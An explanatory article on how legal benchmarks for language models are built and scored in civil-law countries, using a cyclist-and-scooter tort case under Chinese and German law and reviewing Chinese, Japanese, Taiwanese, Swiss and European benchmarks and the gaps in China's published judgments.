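# Legal benchmarks for language models in civil-law countries: how they are built and checked

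## Civil-law reasoning and the parts of a benchmark

A legal benchmark for language models is a fixed set of legal tasks and a method for marking the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and compare the marks. Some tasks are exam questions with one right option, while others require the model to write a full legal opinion or draft a court judgment. The best-known benchmark, LegalBench, consists mostly of American law. Researchers elsewhere have built their own, such as LawBench for China and BenGER for Germany, because lawyers there start from a different kind of legal source and set out their reasoning differently.

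### Codes, provisions and elements

A civil-law system is a legal system whose main source of law is enacted codes and statutes, not earlier court decisions. In the common law of England and the United States, by contrast, the rulings of higher courts bind lower ones and are themselves a source of law. "Civil law" also means the law between private persons, as opposed to criminal law, and a "civil code" is a code of civil law in this narrower sense. The French and German codes shaped most of the others. The French code of 1804 was the main model in the nineteenth century, and the German code took over that role from about 1900, especially, as Brüggemeier (2011) notes, in Japan, Russia, Brazil and China.

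A code consists of numbered provisions, and most of the provisions that decide cases have the same logical form: if certain conditions hold, a certain legal consequence follows. The conditions are the provision's elements. A lawyer with a new case looks for a provision whose consequence is the thing the client wants, say payment of a sum of money, and then checks the elements one at a time. For a provision with four elements, the structure is

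E1 and E2 and E3 and E4 → legal consequence.

If one element fails, the consequence does not follow from that provision, though it may still follow from another.

Lawyers call this a legal syllogism, reasoning from a rule (the major premise) and the facts (the minor premise) to a legal conclusion. The minor premise is usually the hard part, because statutes use general terms such as "fault" and "property", while clients describe particular things such as a phone or a broken mirror. Subsumption connects the two by showing whether the concrete facts meet each element of the rule.

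Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, treat subsumption as the core of legal reasoning in Germany and, more broadly, in many civil-law countries. They contrast it with common-law reasoning, which in their account runs mainly through analogy to precedent. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because American lawyers apply statutes every day and German lawyers consult court decisions when they interpret a contested element. The two traditions still differ in where a legal argument has to begin and end.

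### A cyclist and a parked scooter

Chen is reading a message on his phone while cycling through a Chinese city. He hits an electric scooter that Zhao has left in a marked parking bay and breaks its mirror. Zhao pays 200 yuan for a new mirror and wants Chen to cover the cost.

Article 1165(1) of China's Civil Code has been in force since 2021. In close translation, it provides that an actor who through fault infringes another person's civil rights or interests and causes damage shall bear tort liability. Tort liability is liability for a wrong outside any contract. The provision has four elements.

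| Element | Chinese wording | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement of another's civil rights or interests | 侵害他人民事权益 | The scooter belongs to Zhao, and Chen rode into it. |
| Fault | 因过错 | A careful rider watches the road. Chen was reading his phone. |
| Damage | 损害 | The mirror is broken, and a new one cost 200 yuan. |
| Causation | 造成 | The mirror was whole before the collision and broke in it. |

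The facts meet all four elements, so Chen is liable. Under Article 1184, courts calculate property loss by the market price at the time of the damage or by another reasonable method, which here gives 200 yuan.

Small changes to the facts bring in other provisions. If Zhao had left the scooter across the cycle lane, Article 1173 would allow the court to reduce Chen's liability, because the victim was also at fault. The type of scooter matters too. Many light electric scooters count as non-motor vehicles in Chinese traffic law. A petrol scooter is a motor vehicle, and Article 1208 refers traffic accidents involving motor vehicles to the road traffic statutes. A careless question-writer might write only "scooter", leaving a gap that a good lawyer would notice.

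A translation can also drop an element of a legal rule. The English version in China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020) leaves out the words for "causing damage" in Article 1165(1), although the Chinese text printed beside it has them. Wang's *English Translation of Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2021) keeps them. Anyone who built a test from the first translation alone would count too few elements and would hold a cyclist liable under that provision for a harmless bump. The English edition that China Daily hosts carries a note that the Chinese text prevails, and benchmark builders need the same rule.

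The number of elements of tort liability is unclear even from the Chinese text. Some Chinese scholars treat unlawfulness as a separate element, while others treat it as part of fault. Whoever writes the marking scheme must choose one view or accept both.

Chinese judges also use legal texts other than the code. The Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations, which are general rules on how to apply a statute. They have legal force, and courts cite them in judgments alongside the statute. The court issued one on the tort book of the Civil Code in 2024. Since 2010 it has also run a system of guiding cases, selected decisions that lower courts should refer to when they decide similar disputes. Under the court's 2015 rules, a judge may cite a guiding case in the reasons for a judgment but not as its legal basis, so these cases can influence decisions without being precedents in the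 English sense.

Partly for this reason, some scholars do not class China simply as a civil-law country. Zweigert and Kötz's standard textbook on comparative law covers Chinese law in a separate part on the Far East, and other writers stress the socialist institutions that China took over from the Soviet Union. For a benchmark, the label matters less than which sources of law apply. A reference answer (the answer the benchmark treats as correct) is incomplete if it cites the right article but omits the judicial interpretation that determines how to read it.

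### The same case as a German opinion

German law students learn to write out subsumption in a form called the Gutachten, a legal opinion that reasons from question to conclusion. *Der Gutachtenstil*, a teaching handout from FernUniversität in Hagen, begins by asking who wants what from whom, and on the basis of which provision. The writer then takes each requirement in turn, naming it, defining it, comparing the facts with the definition and stating the result.

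Students also have to examine the possible claims in a set order. Castendiek and Wiest (2024), in *Juristische Gutachtentechnik*, put contract claims before tort claims. Within tort they start with liability that needs no fault, go on to liability where the law presumes fault, and finish with liability where the victim must prove it, because the claim that is easiest to establish should come first. The owner and the rider in the scooter case have no contract. The strict liability of motor-vehicle keepers does not reach a bicycle. That leaves section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, under which a person who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or other right must make good the resulting damage. With O for the owner, R for the rider and a mirror that costs 80 euros, a short Gutachten runs like this:

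> O could have a claim against R for payment of 80 euros under section 823(1) BGB. For this, R must have injured a right that the provision protects. Property is such a right, and a person injures it by damaging the thing itself. R broke the mirror of O's scooter. R has therefore injured O's property. R's conduct must have caused the injury. Conduct is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. If R had not ridden into the scooter, the mirror would not have broken. R's conduct therefore caused the injury. R must have acted unlawfully. Injuring another's property is unlawful unless there is a justification, such as consent. The facts show none. R therefore acted unlawfully. R must also have acted intentionally or negligently. Under section 276(2) BGB, a person who does not take the necessary care acts negligently. Cyclists in traffic must watch the road, and R was looking at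 a phone. R therefore acted negligently. O must have suffered damage through the injury. O has to spend 80 euros on a new mirror, and section 249(2) BGB allows O to demand that sum in place of a repair. O therefore has a claim against R for payment of 80 euros under section 823(1) BGB.

A complete opinion would also cover whether the claim has since lapsed, for instance because R has already paid, and whether O can still enforce it. Neither is at issue on these facts.

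German law reaches the same result as Chinese law, but it treats unlawfulness as a separate step and protects different interests. Section 823(1) lists specific rights, and Saarland University's course materials, *Außervertragliches Haftungsrecht*, explain that the basic German tort provisions do not protect a person's wealth as such. Suppose O delivers meals for a restaurant, and the restaurant loses a day's orders because the scooter is in the workshop. The restaurant has lost money, but R has injured none of its listed rights, so its claim under section 823(1) fails at the first element. China's Article 1165 covers civil "rights and interests", which leaves more room for argument. A marking scheme translated from one country to the other would award points for the wrong steps.

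In the judgment style, German judges state the result first and then the reasons. Jura Online's exam-preparation slides *Entscheidungsgründe* give the order as result, statute or definition, intermediate result, subsumption. The scooter judgment would open: "The claimant can demand 80 euros from the defendant under section 823(1) BGB. The defendant negligently damaged the claimant's property, for he rode into the parked scooter while looking at his phone." The judge does not write "could" or "must have", and skips points that nobody disputes. Chinese judgments have a fixed six-part structure that puts the reasons before the order to the parties, so not all civil-law courts state the result first. A model can get the law right and still lose marks for writing in the wrong form.

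### What a benchmark consists of

Every benchmark has five parts: items, prompts, reference answers, a scorer and an aggregate score. The scooter case can illustrate each.

An item is a single test case, here the story of Chen and Zhao plus a question. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), divides legal tasks into decision tasks, where the model picks, ranks or predicts something, and generation tasks, where it writes text. For example, "Must Chen pay, yes or no?" is a decision task, and "Advise Zhao on his claim" is a generation task.

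The prompt is everything the model receives: the item, the instructions around it and sometimes worked examples or legal texts. Its wording changes what the test measures. If the prompt quotes Article 1165, the model only has to apply it. Otherwise, the model must also recall the provision from training or find it with a search tool.

The reference answer is one word for the yes-or-no version and a model solution for the written version. The model solution often comes with a rubric, which lists the points an answer should contain and the marks for each.

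The scorer compares the model's output with the reference answer. For decision tasks, it can count matches. For written answers, Hu and colleagues describe three common methods: human graders, an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) and automatic measures of similarity to the reference text. A popular similarity measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and relates it to their lengths. Suppose the reference answer is "Chen must pay Zhao for the broken mirror". The wrong answer "Chen need not pay Zhao for the broken mirror" shares seven words with it in order, and the two sentences have seventeen words in total, so the score is 2 × 7 / 17, or 0.82 out of 1. The right answer "The cyclist is liable for repair costs" shares one word and scores 0.13. Hu and colleagues object to such measures because small differences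 in wording can greatly change the legal meaning, and in this example ROUGE-L gives the wrong answer the higher score. They also doubt LLM judges, since a model that reasons poorly about law may not recognise good legal reasoning in other models' answers.

Finally, the aggregate score combines the results on all items into one number, usually an average. It depends on the choice of scorer. A ten-mark rubric for the scooter case might give two marks for the correct provision, one and a half for each of the four elements and two for the conclusion. The answer "Chen must pay, because he was careless" would then earn two marks for the conclusion and one and a half for fault, or 35%, whereas it would earn 100% as an answer to the yes-or-no question.

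### Why IRAC fits codified law imperfectly

American law schools teach IRAC, in which students identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) uses this scheme to help organise 162 tasks drawn from 36 sources. The tasks test six kinds of legal reasoning: issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-application, rule-conclusion, interpretation of legal texts and understanding of legal rhetoric. All the tasks are in English, and the benchmark's builders say it leans towards American law and contracts.

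IRAC and the Gutachten look alike at first, and some LegalBench tasks come close to subsumption. One asks whether the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commerce adopted across the United States, governs the sale of a bicycle. An explanation gets credit for analysis only if it includes the inference that a bike is a "good", which is effectively a subsumption. Guha and colleagues think their framework extends easily to other countries' law, but Hu and colleagues think IRAC fits common law more naturally and may need adapting for civil-law traditions. They do not say how, but the worked cases above suggest where the problems are.

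Civil-law and common-law reasoning differ partly in the rule step. To illustrate IRAC, Guha and colleagues ask where a company has its "principal place of business". The rule comes from a Supreme Court decision, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which located it where the company's senior officers direct its activities. A lawyer can state such a rule in several acceptable ways, but a rule in a codified system has an official wording and a number. An answer that cites the wrong article is therefore wrong from the start, even if it reasons well. The choice of provision also determines what has to be proved, so a German student who asks "on what basis?" is asking about the issue and the rule together.

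IRAC also treats application as a single step, whereas reasoning under codified law repeats it for every element and often nests one application inside another. The Hagen handout works through the sale of a sofa for 100 euros. The claim needs a contract, the contract needs an offer, the offer needs a declaration of intent, and the declaration has a subjective side, which includes the will to act at all. The will to act is five levels below the claim, and each level has its own definition or test. If a benchmark gives a single mark for application, the mark doesn't show at which level an answer failed.

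LegalBench uses IRAC to sort tasks, and each task tests one kind of reasoning in isolation. In the rule-conclusion tasks, the prompt always contains the relevant rule. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since a law exam requires all the steps together, each building on the one before. The limitation is serious for codified law, where finding the right provision is a large part of the work.

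The aggregate score makes this even harder to see. In the *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* of Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Fable 5 led on 1 October 2026 with 88.56%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored only about two and a half points lower. By one of the paper's counts, 118 of the 162 tasks test interpretation, mostly of clauses in contracts and policies, and five test rule-recall. If every task counted equally, a model that scored zero on rule-recall and 90% on all the other tasks would still average 87%.

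## Exam questions and other tasks with a fixed answer

Some legal tasks have one right answer per item, such as option C, "false" or "theft", so a program can mark them without evaluating any reasoning. Benchmark builders in civil-law countries take such items from licensing exams, which come with official answer keys, and from court judgments, where the description of the facts can serve as the question and the judge's decision as the answer. In both cases the answers already exist, so the builders don't have to pay lawyers to write them.

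### The first Chinese suites

In 2018 the Challenge of AI in Law (CAIL), a Chinese competition, released a dataset of criminal judgments called CAIL2018. Hu and colleagues put its size at 2.6 million cases. For each case, a system has to predict the applicable provisions, the charge and the prison term. An item might describe a man who took a phone from a shop counter, and the answers might be Article 264 of the Criminal Law, theft and eight months. Treating the court's decision as the right answer works well for the charge but less well for the sentence, since another court could lawfully have given the man ten months.

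JEC-QA followed with 26,365 questions from the National Judicial Examination, which Chinese judges, prosecutors and lawyers had to pass. Researchers built both datasets for systems trained on one task at a time. A chatbot can attempt any task, so later researchers combined many tasks into one suite.

LawBench (2023) has about 10,000 questions at three levels: memorise (such as reciting an article), understand (such as identifying the disputed issue in a case) and apply (such as predicting a criminal sentence). Some judgment-prediction questions come in two forms, with and without the text of the relevant statute. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TW-LegalBench* that models generally did better with the text, so some of their apparent weakness in applying the law was weak recall.

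*LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of how builders assemble a suite. It defines three levels based on the legal syllogism: retrieving basic information, drawing simple legal inferences and handling complex applications. The team chose 14 tasks to fill these levels and looked for an existing dataset for each. CAIL2018 supplied 1,000 items on finding the right provision, JEC-QA supplied 855 exam questions, and a 2021 competition supplied 306 items on identifying the disputed issue. The team then wrote a prompt for each task, tried the prompts on ChatGPT and had legal experts confirm them. The finished suite has 11,605 items.

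To combine the scores, Dai and colleagues averaged the tasks within each level and then averaged the three levels. Since the top level has three tasks and the middle one has six, each top-level task counts for 11% of the total and each middle-level task for under 6%. All three top-level tasks require free text, which a program marks by word overlap with ROUGE. Most of the others are multiple-choice tasks, which it marks with F1. Dai and colleagues concluded that models could apparently handle complex legal work while failing at some basic tasks, but ROUGE and F1 scores are not directly comparable. They also had legal experts read the answers to two of the top-level tasks. The experts found that fluent writing covered gaps in legal logic only where the task was lenient.

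LexEval is larger, with 23 tasks and 14,150 questions according to *Computational Law* (2025), a survey of legal datasets. Its builders sorted the tasks by six abilities: memorisation, understanding, logical inference, discrimination (telling relevant law from irrelevant law), generation and ethics. They took some questions from older datasets, including CAIL and JEC-QA, and added others from the newer national qualification exam and from experts who wrote them for LexEval. Hu and colleagues call it the most comprehensive test of accuracy on legal tasks, but they find its questions too tidy. For example, the privacy questions test whether a model knows privacy law, not whether it would keep a client's secret.

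These suites are now mainly of historical interest. Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and a set of small Chinese and Llama models, all since replaced by newer ones. China's Civil Code also replaced separate statutes on contract, tort and property in 2021, so older exam questions in those fields rest on repealed provisions. Chinese researchers have since written new exam-style questions and begun testing models on written case analysis, which graders mark against a rubric.

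Liu, Luo and colleagues published *LexGenius*, the main new set of exam-style questions, in December 2025. They avoided existing datasets and collected recent exam questions and court cases. They kept suitable questions that had a single answer and used a language model to rewrite those with several. A language model also wrote the questions on ethics and social impact, based on real cases. Two law students independently scored each question for legal accuracy, uniqueness of the answer and three other criteria, and a third settled large disagreements. The finished set has 8,385 questions.

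DeepSeek-R1 came first among 12 models with 64.9%, while a group of six legal professionals scored 87.6%. The gap was widest on applying the law, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 46% and the professionals 89%. On the ethics and social-impact abilities, it scored 71% and they scored 86%. Models may find questions easier when another model wrote them. Liu and colleagues conclude that even the best models lag behind human lawyers, but most of the 12 models they tested were small, and the only ones from OpenAI were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Much stronger models were already available at the time.

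### One bar exam, two conversions

Japan's bar exam has an essay part and a multiple-choice part called *tantō-shiki*. In the multiple-choice part, a question usually consists of several statements that the candidate must judge together. One question on constitutional rights in criminal procedure has three:

- The guarantee of due process in Article 31 may extend to administrative procedure, and the person affected must then always receive advance notice and a chance to respond.
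- Article 35 protects private spheres comparable to the home, and not only homes, papers and belongings.
- The right against self-incrimination in Article 38(1) generally covers stating one's own name.

Candidates write 1 for a correct statement and 2 for an incorrect one. The right answer here is 2, 1, 2.

In *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) turned questions like this into true/false items. They downloaded the exams of 2015 to 2024 from the Ministry of Justice, converted the PDFs into structured text and split each question into its statements. Each statement kept the instruction, topic and background story needed to judge it. They dropped 52 questions that did not fit the format, 46 of them on the Penal Code, and checked the labels by hand. The final dataset has 3,464 items, with 1,998 on the Civil Code, 811 on the Penal Code and 655 on the Constitution. The question above becomes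 three items with the answers false, true and false.

A model had to reply with only 1 or 0, and the scorer counted anything else as "false". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.055 without examples in the prompt, because it kept adding explanations, and 0.751 with four examples. The best result was 0.861, from Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on and four examples.

Cao and colleagues give 0.488 as the F1 score for random guessing, but always answering "true" would score higher. Since 47.6% of the statements are true, that strategy would have a precision of 0.476, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.645. GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly lower than this, at 0.632 without examples.

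*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, January 2026) keeps the questions whole. Its dataset has 460 questions from the 2019 to 2024 exams, with the 2024 exam held back as the test. It also keeps the official marking. When several questions are marked as a group, a candidate loses two points for one mistake and all the points for two. In a group of five questions worth four points, for example, four right answers earn two points and three earn none. The exam is worth 175 points. In 2024 the pass mark was 93, and candidates also needed 40% in each of the three subjects.

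| | Cao and colleagues | Shin |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One statement | One whole question |
| Chance of guessing right | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8, with three true/false statements |
| Marking | F1 over all statements | Official points, with a pass mark |
| GPT-4.1 without examples or extra training | F1 of 0.724 | 67 of 175 points, 40% of questions right |

The same model can look competent on the true/false version and fail badly on the intact version. Much of the difference comes from having to judge several statements correctly in a row. A model that judges each statement correctly 73% of the time, with independent errors, gets three in a row right only 39% of the time. The true/false version measures knowledge of single legal propositions and shows which subjects are weak, while the intact version measures whether a candidate with that knowledge would pass.

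Shin also trained GPT-4.1 further. After training on JBE-QA's separate statements, it scored 64 points, slightly less than before. After training on whole questions from earlier years, it scored 92.3. When the model was then given its own answers and corrected clear mistakes, its score rose to 94.7, just over the pass mark. Shin argues that training on separate statements does not teach a model to weigh them together. The answers to those statements are also never longer than one digit, so part of the loss may be due to format. The passing score is an average of three runs on one year's multiple-choice paper. Shin did not test the essays.

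### Larger collections from Taiwan and Switzerland

TW-LegalBench, which appeared in June 2026, consists mostly of questions from Taiwan's national exams. Chen and colleagues collected 16,493 multiple-choice questions that the authorities set for 18 professional fields between 2020 and 2024. Two research assistants read each question and recorded the statute it concerned. Earlier Taiwanese benchmarks grouped quite different statutes under a single heading such as "administrative law", which hid where a model was weak.

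Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the 13 models with 81.0%, ahead of GPT-5 with 76.7% and GPT-5.2 with 73.9%. Chen and colleagues estimate from the admission cutoffs that a human candidate needs roughly 70 to 80%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.4% on constitutional law, which has few provisions and seldom changes, and 78.1% on administrative law, which has many and changes often. All 13 models got the same 290 questions wrong. These questions covered 149 statutes, most of them little known, such as the law on the organisation of the National Palace Museum.

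The benchmark also has 117 essay questions from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. Two LLMs marked the answers against the official scoring points. Five models reached the pass mark for lawyers, but none reached the much higher one for judges and prosecutors.

For verdict prediction, Chen and colleagues gathered 14,325 first-instance criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024. The test uses 535 of them, five for each of 107 crime categories, and the rest are training data. Using the same number for each category stops common crimes from dominating the average, but the average then doesn't reflect a court's ordinary caseload. A model reads the facts and writes the applicable provisions, the reasons and the verdict. A program marks the provisions and the verdict.

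Sonnet 4.5 came within three months of the actual prison term in 50% of cases, but its accuracy on provisions was 5.7%. The best result on provisions, 9.9%, came from a small model trained on Taiwanese text. Chen and colleagues attributed this result to memorised judgments.

One of the sentencing scores makes weak models look better than they are. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, uses a method from LawBench based on the distance between the predicted and actual terms on a logarithmic scale. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.704 even though its predictions were within three months of the actual term in only 1.3% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.907.

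*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses 340 exams from 116 law courses at the University of Zurich, dating from 2016 to 2023. The questions are in German or English and cover Swiss, European and international law. Of the 7,537 questions, 2,841 are open and 4,696 are multiple-choice. The original exams contained only 398 multiple-choice and 363 true/false questions. Fan and colleagues made the larger set by splitting these into statements and recombining them at random, with two to five statements per question. Each answer option names a combination of statements, such as "i and iii".

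With five statements there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so an item can offer up to 32 options, which lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to about 3%. The method has two drawbacks. Each original question yields six items on average, so a model can lose several marks for one misunderstanding. Longer items are also harder even when the law they test is not. For example, a model that judges 90% of statements correctly gets all five right only 59% of the time.

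Each open question has a reference answer and guidance on the expected reasoning. A group of LLM judges marks the responses. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 70.2 out of 100. Fan and colleagues found that models struggled most with open questions that required several connected steps.

### When the input contains the answer

Court registries publish decisions with data fields for the type of court, the form of the decision and the area of law. Benchmark builders can use these fields as ready-made answers. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) does this to set the same tasks in France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, and a companion benchmark covers Ukraine. The first version of *Multi-Legal-Bench*, from May 2026, presented the tasks as a test of legal reasoning across countries.

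That design turned out not to be a reliable test of reasoning. In a later version, Ovcharov wrote a simple program that reads the first 1,500 characters of a decision and picks the answer whose name appears there. In the Dutch task, a model has to distinguish a court's judgment from an advisory opinion of the Procurator General. The program got 96% right because the published text usually names the type of document. Always giving the more common answer would get 50%. On the French task of identifying the type of court, the program got 84%.

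Ovcharov then blanked out the answer names and ran the models again. Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch task, while Claude Sonnet 5's scores hardly changed on five of the six tasks that leaked answers in this way. Nine models had scored within 0.6 points of each other on the Dutch task, but the gap between best and worst grew to 47.6 points once the names were hidden, so the leak had made weak models look as good as strong ones.

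The first version also had a scoring error. The scorer accepted only Czech words without accents, so it marked *usnesení* (a procedural decision) as wrong. Correcting this raised scores on one Czech task from a range of 0.3–74.8% to 69.8–93.1%, and Ovcharov withdrew several findings.

Only the results with the names hidden, and those on tasks where the text never gave the answer away, remain usable. One task of the second kind is predicting the outcome of French cases from the facts alone. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 44.2%, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome. Most of these cases come from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. It reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not re-examine the facts, so the facts alone are a poor basis for predicting its decisions.

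### Testing a single step of the analysis

Some fixed-answer tasks, such as LAiW's items on the disputed issue, cover one step that a lawyer takes before reaching a result. Another early step in Chinese civil cases is to identify the legal relation between the parties, meaning a relationship that the law regulates, such as that between buyer and seller. The judge uses this relation to decide which rights and duties to look for.

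Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 265 legal relations in nine areas of civil law for *LexRel*. They began with terms from court judgments, and two senior legal scholars then revised and extended the list. For the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 extracted the facts from real judgments and proposed relations, and six annotators with law degrees corrected its drafts. After they removed cases without an identifiable relation, 1,140 items remained.

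The model first picks the relation from the list, then gives its subject, object, and content (the rights and duties involved). For the scooter accident, it would have to choose a tort relation, name Chen and Zhao, and state Chen's duty to compensate Zhao. These details depend on the relation, so a wrong relation usually makes them wrong too.

Of the models that Cai and colleagues tested without extra training, o3-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.762 for the relation and 0.382 for its details. When every relation counts equally, however rare, these scores fall to 0.441 and 0.129. Models recognise the common disputes but often miss unusual ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The details of a relation are a short paragraph rather than a label, so the second step fits the idea of a fixed answer only loosely.

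### What a right answer can show

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses can score far above the usual estimate of 25%. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions that Ukraine's judicial commission had published for the selection of appeal judges. He showed models only the four options, without the question. In one item, two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, so a model that knows the code can find the right answer without seeing the question.

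Ovcharov tried to repair the test by removing every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128 questions, again without seeing the question text, Haiku scored 20%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Ovcharov checked whether the models had memorised the published questions and found no evidence that this explained their scores. The models still need legal knowledge to recognise the typical wording of a statute, but the test is meant to measure more than that. Models given only the options from LEXAM scored at chance level, because an option such as "i and iii" means nothing without the question.

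A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. For example, a model that applies a rule that cyclists are liable for every collision, whether or not they were careless, would correctly answer that Chen must pay for Zhao's mirror and get full marks.

Wrong answers are hard to interpret too. In one Taiwanese question, a widower gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop. He dies leaving 3 million in cash, and the model must work out how much the first son inherits. Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code adds gifts for starting a business back into the estate, but not gifts for study. The estate is therefore 4.5 million, and the first son receives half of it, 2.25 million. All 13 models in the study by Chen and colleagues got this wrong, and 11 of them answered 1.5 million. A model can reach that figure by ignoring both gifts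 or by adding both back (half of 6 million, less the 1.5 million already received). In the first case it has failed to recall or apply the rule, and in the second it has applied the rule to a gift the rule doesn't cover, but both errors get the same score.

Models that score about the same on questions with a fixed answer can differ much more in their written answers. On Taiwan's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B scored less than three points apart. On the essays, the LLM judges marked 52 scoring points as fully correct in GPT-4o's answers and 115 in Qwen3-235B's.

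The newest scores are close to the maximum. With the question visible, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 95.8% of a sample of 400 of the filtered Ukrainian questions in August 2026. That leaves about 17 mistakes, some of which may be errors in the answer key. Distinguishing two models at this level would take a much larger test. Filtering out easy questions may not help for long. Ovcharov suspects, but has not shown, that each round of filtering against current models would remove the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, and that the next generation of models could still guess the rest.

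## Where the cases come from

Benchmark builders take their cases from four main sources: published court judgments, exam and teaching material, the files of law firms and advice services, and cases that lawyers write for the benchmark. The sources differ in how tidy the facts are, whether the cases come with answers, and how likely a model is to have been trained on them.

| Source | What it offers | What it costs | What it leaves out |
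|---|---|---|---|
| Published judgments | Real disputes in large numbers, each with a court's decision | Cleaning the texts and removing personal data | Cases that courts keep offline |
| Exam and teaching material | Clear facts, a model solution and planned coverage of the syllabus | Permission from the copyright holder | Conflicting evidence and muddled stories |
| Law-firm and consultation files | Problems as clients describe them | Anonymisation and many hours of expert work | Often a court decision to serve as the answer |
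| Newly written cases | Text that no model has read before | Lawyers' time, so the sets stay small | Complications that the writer did not think of |

### What a judgment contains

In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) test whether models can write the reasons and the order for 3,462 real Chinese cases. They split each judgment into its six parts. They give the model the header, the parties' claims and the court's findings of fact, and use the court's own reasons and order as the reference answer.

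The findings of fact make this task easier than a judge's real work, because a judge writes them knowing the result and includes the facts that support it. In the scooter case, two witnesses might have disagreed about whether Zhao had parked inside the marked bay, but the judgment may state only that he had. A model that reads the judgment doesn't have to weigh the testimony or work out which details matter, so the benchmark tests only whether it can apply the law to settled facts.

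### What Chinese courts publish

Chinese benchmark builders usually take judgments from China Judgments Online, a public website run by the Supreme People's Court. Courts have had to upload their decisions to it since 2014, and by July 2026 it held more than 166 million (Wu and Yang 2026, *Missing Cases in China's Courts*). Coverage was never complete, and it shrank sharply after 2020.

| Year | Documents uploaded (millions) |
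|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 (to 22 December) | 5.1 |
| 2024 (January to November) | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 11.0 |

The figures up to 2023 come from a statement by the court, translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023). The court gave three reasons for the fall. First, the site was hard to search. Second, the documents exposed private information, and some people who had sued an employer were repeatedly turned down for jobs because of judgments online. Third, companies were downloading the documents in bulk to build commercial products. Researchers also collect cases by bulk downloading, so the third reason affects them directly.

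Uploads have since partly recovered. The 2024 figure is from Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024), and the 2025 figure is from the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). Courts concluded 36.2 million cases in 2025 and uploaded about 30 documents for every 100 cases concluded. The ratio is rough because one case can produce several documents and some uploads belong to earlier years.

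China doesn't systematically publish totals for individual courts, so outsiders have to estimate what is missing. Wu and Yang's team uses the case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order, which makes it possible to apply a method that Allied statisticians used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If researchers find k judgments and the highest case number among them is m, the estimated total is

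N = m + m/k − 1.

Suppose a criminal division has 240 judgments online and the highest case number is 480. The estimated total is 480 + 480/240 − 1 = 481 cases, so about half are public. The method assumes that the published numbers are a random sample of the full series. Wu and Yang report that the team checked its estimates against 110 known totals and found median errors of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases.

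By these estimates, courts published about 68% of criminal cases between 2013 and 2018, 57% of administrative cases (mostly disputes between citizens and government agencies) and 40% of civil cases. Coastal provinces tended to publish more than western regions, and Xinjiang and Tibet often published far less. These shares include records with only partial information about a case, so a benchmark could use a smaller share.

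Some gaps are much wider than average. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023) reports that He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, found only 854 judgments online from more than 670,000 administrative cases of 2022. Officials can also remove judgments after publication. ChinaFile's *Verdicts from China's Courts Used to Be Accessible Online* cites a media report that they removed at least 11 million cases in three months of early 2021, some of which may have been restored later. A researcher who repeats an old download may therefore get a different collection.

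The court has also built two newer databases. One gathers judgments from all levels of court, but only court staff can use it. The other, the People's Court Case Database, is public and much smaller. It contains guiding cases and "reference cases", which the Supreme People's Court has reviewed and considers useful models for similar disputes. It had about 3,700 entries when it opened in early 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court launches new database of verdicts*. By March 2026 it had more than 5,300, up from 4,700 a year earlier, according to Zhu (2026) in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*. The court says the entries cover all the common criminal charges and types of civil dispute.

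The Case Database gives benchmark builders clean, officially approved texts. But the court chose these cases because they state a point of law well, so they are a poor guide to ordinary cases. There are also few of them, and lawyers discuss them widely, which makes them more likely to be in a model's training data.

### What missing cases do to a sample

China Judgments Online omits certain types of cases, which distorts a benchmark more than random gaps would. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2016 rules, courts keep divorce cases, crimes by minors and most mediated settlements off the site. Divorce was the third most common type of first-instance civil case in 2025, with 1.19 million concluded, yet a benchmark built from recent uploads will contain almost no divorce cases.

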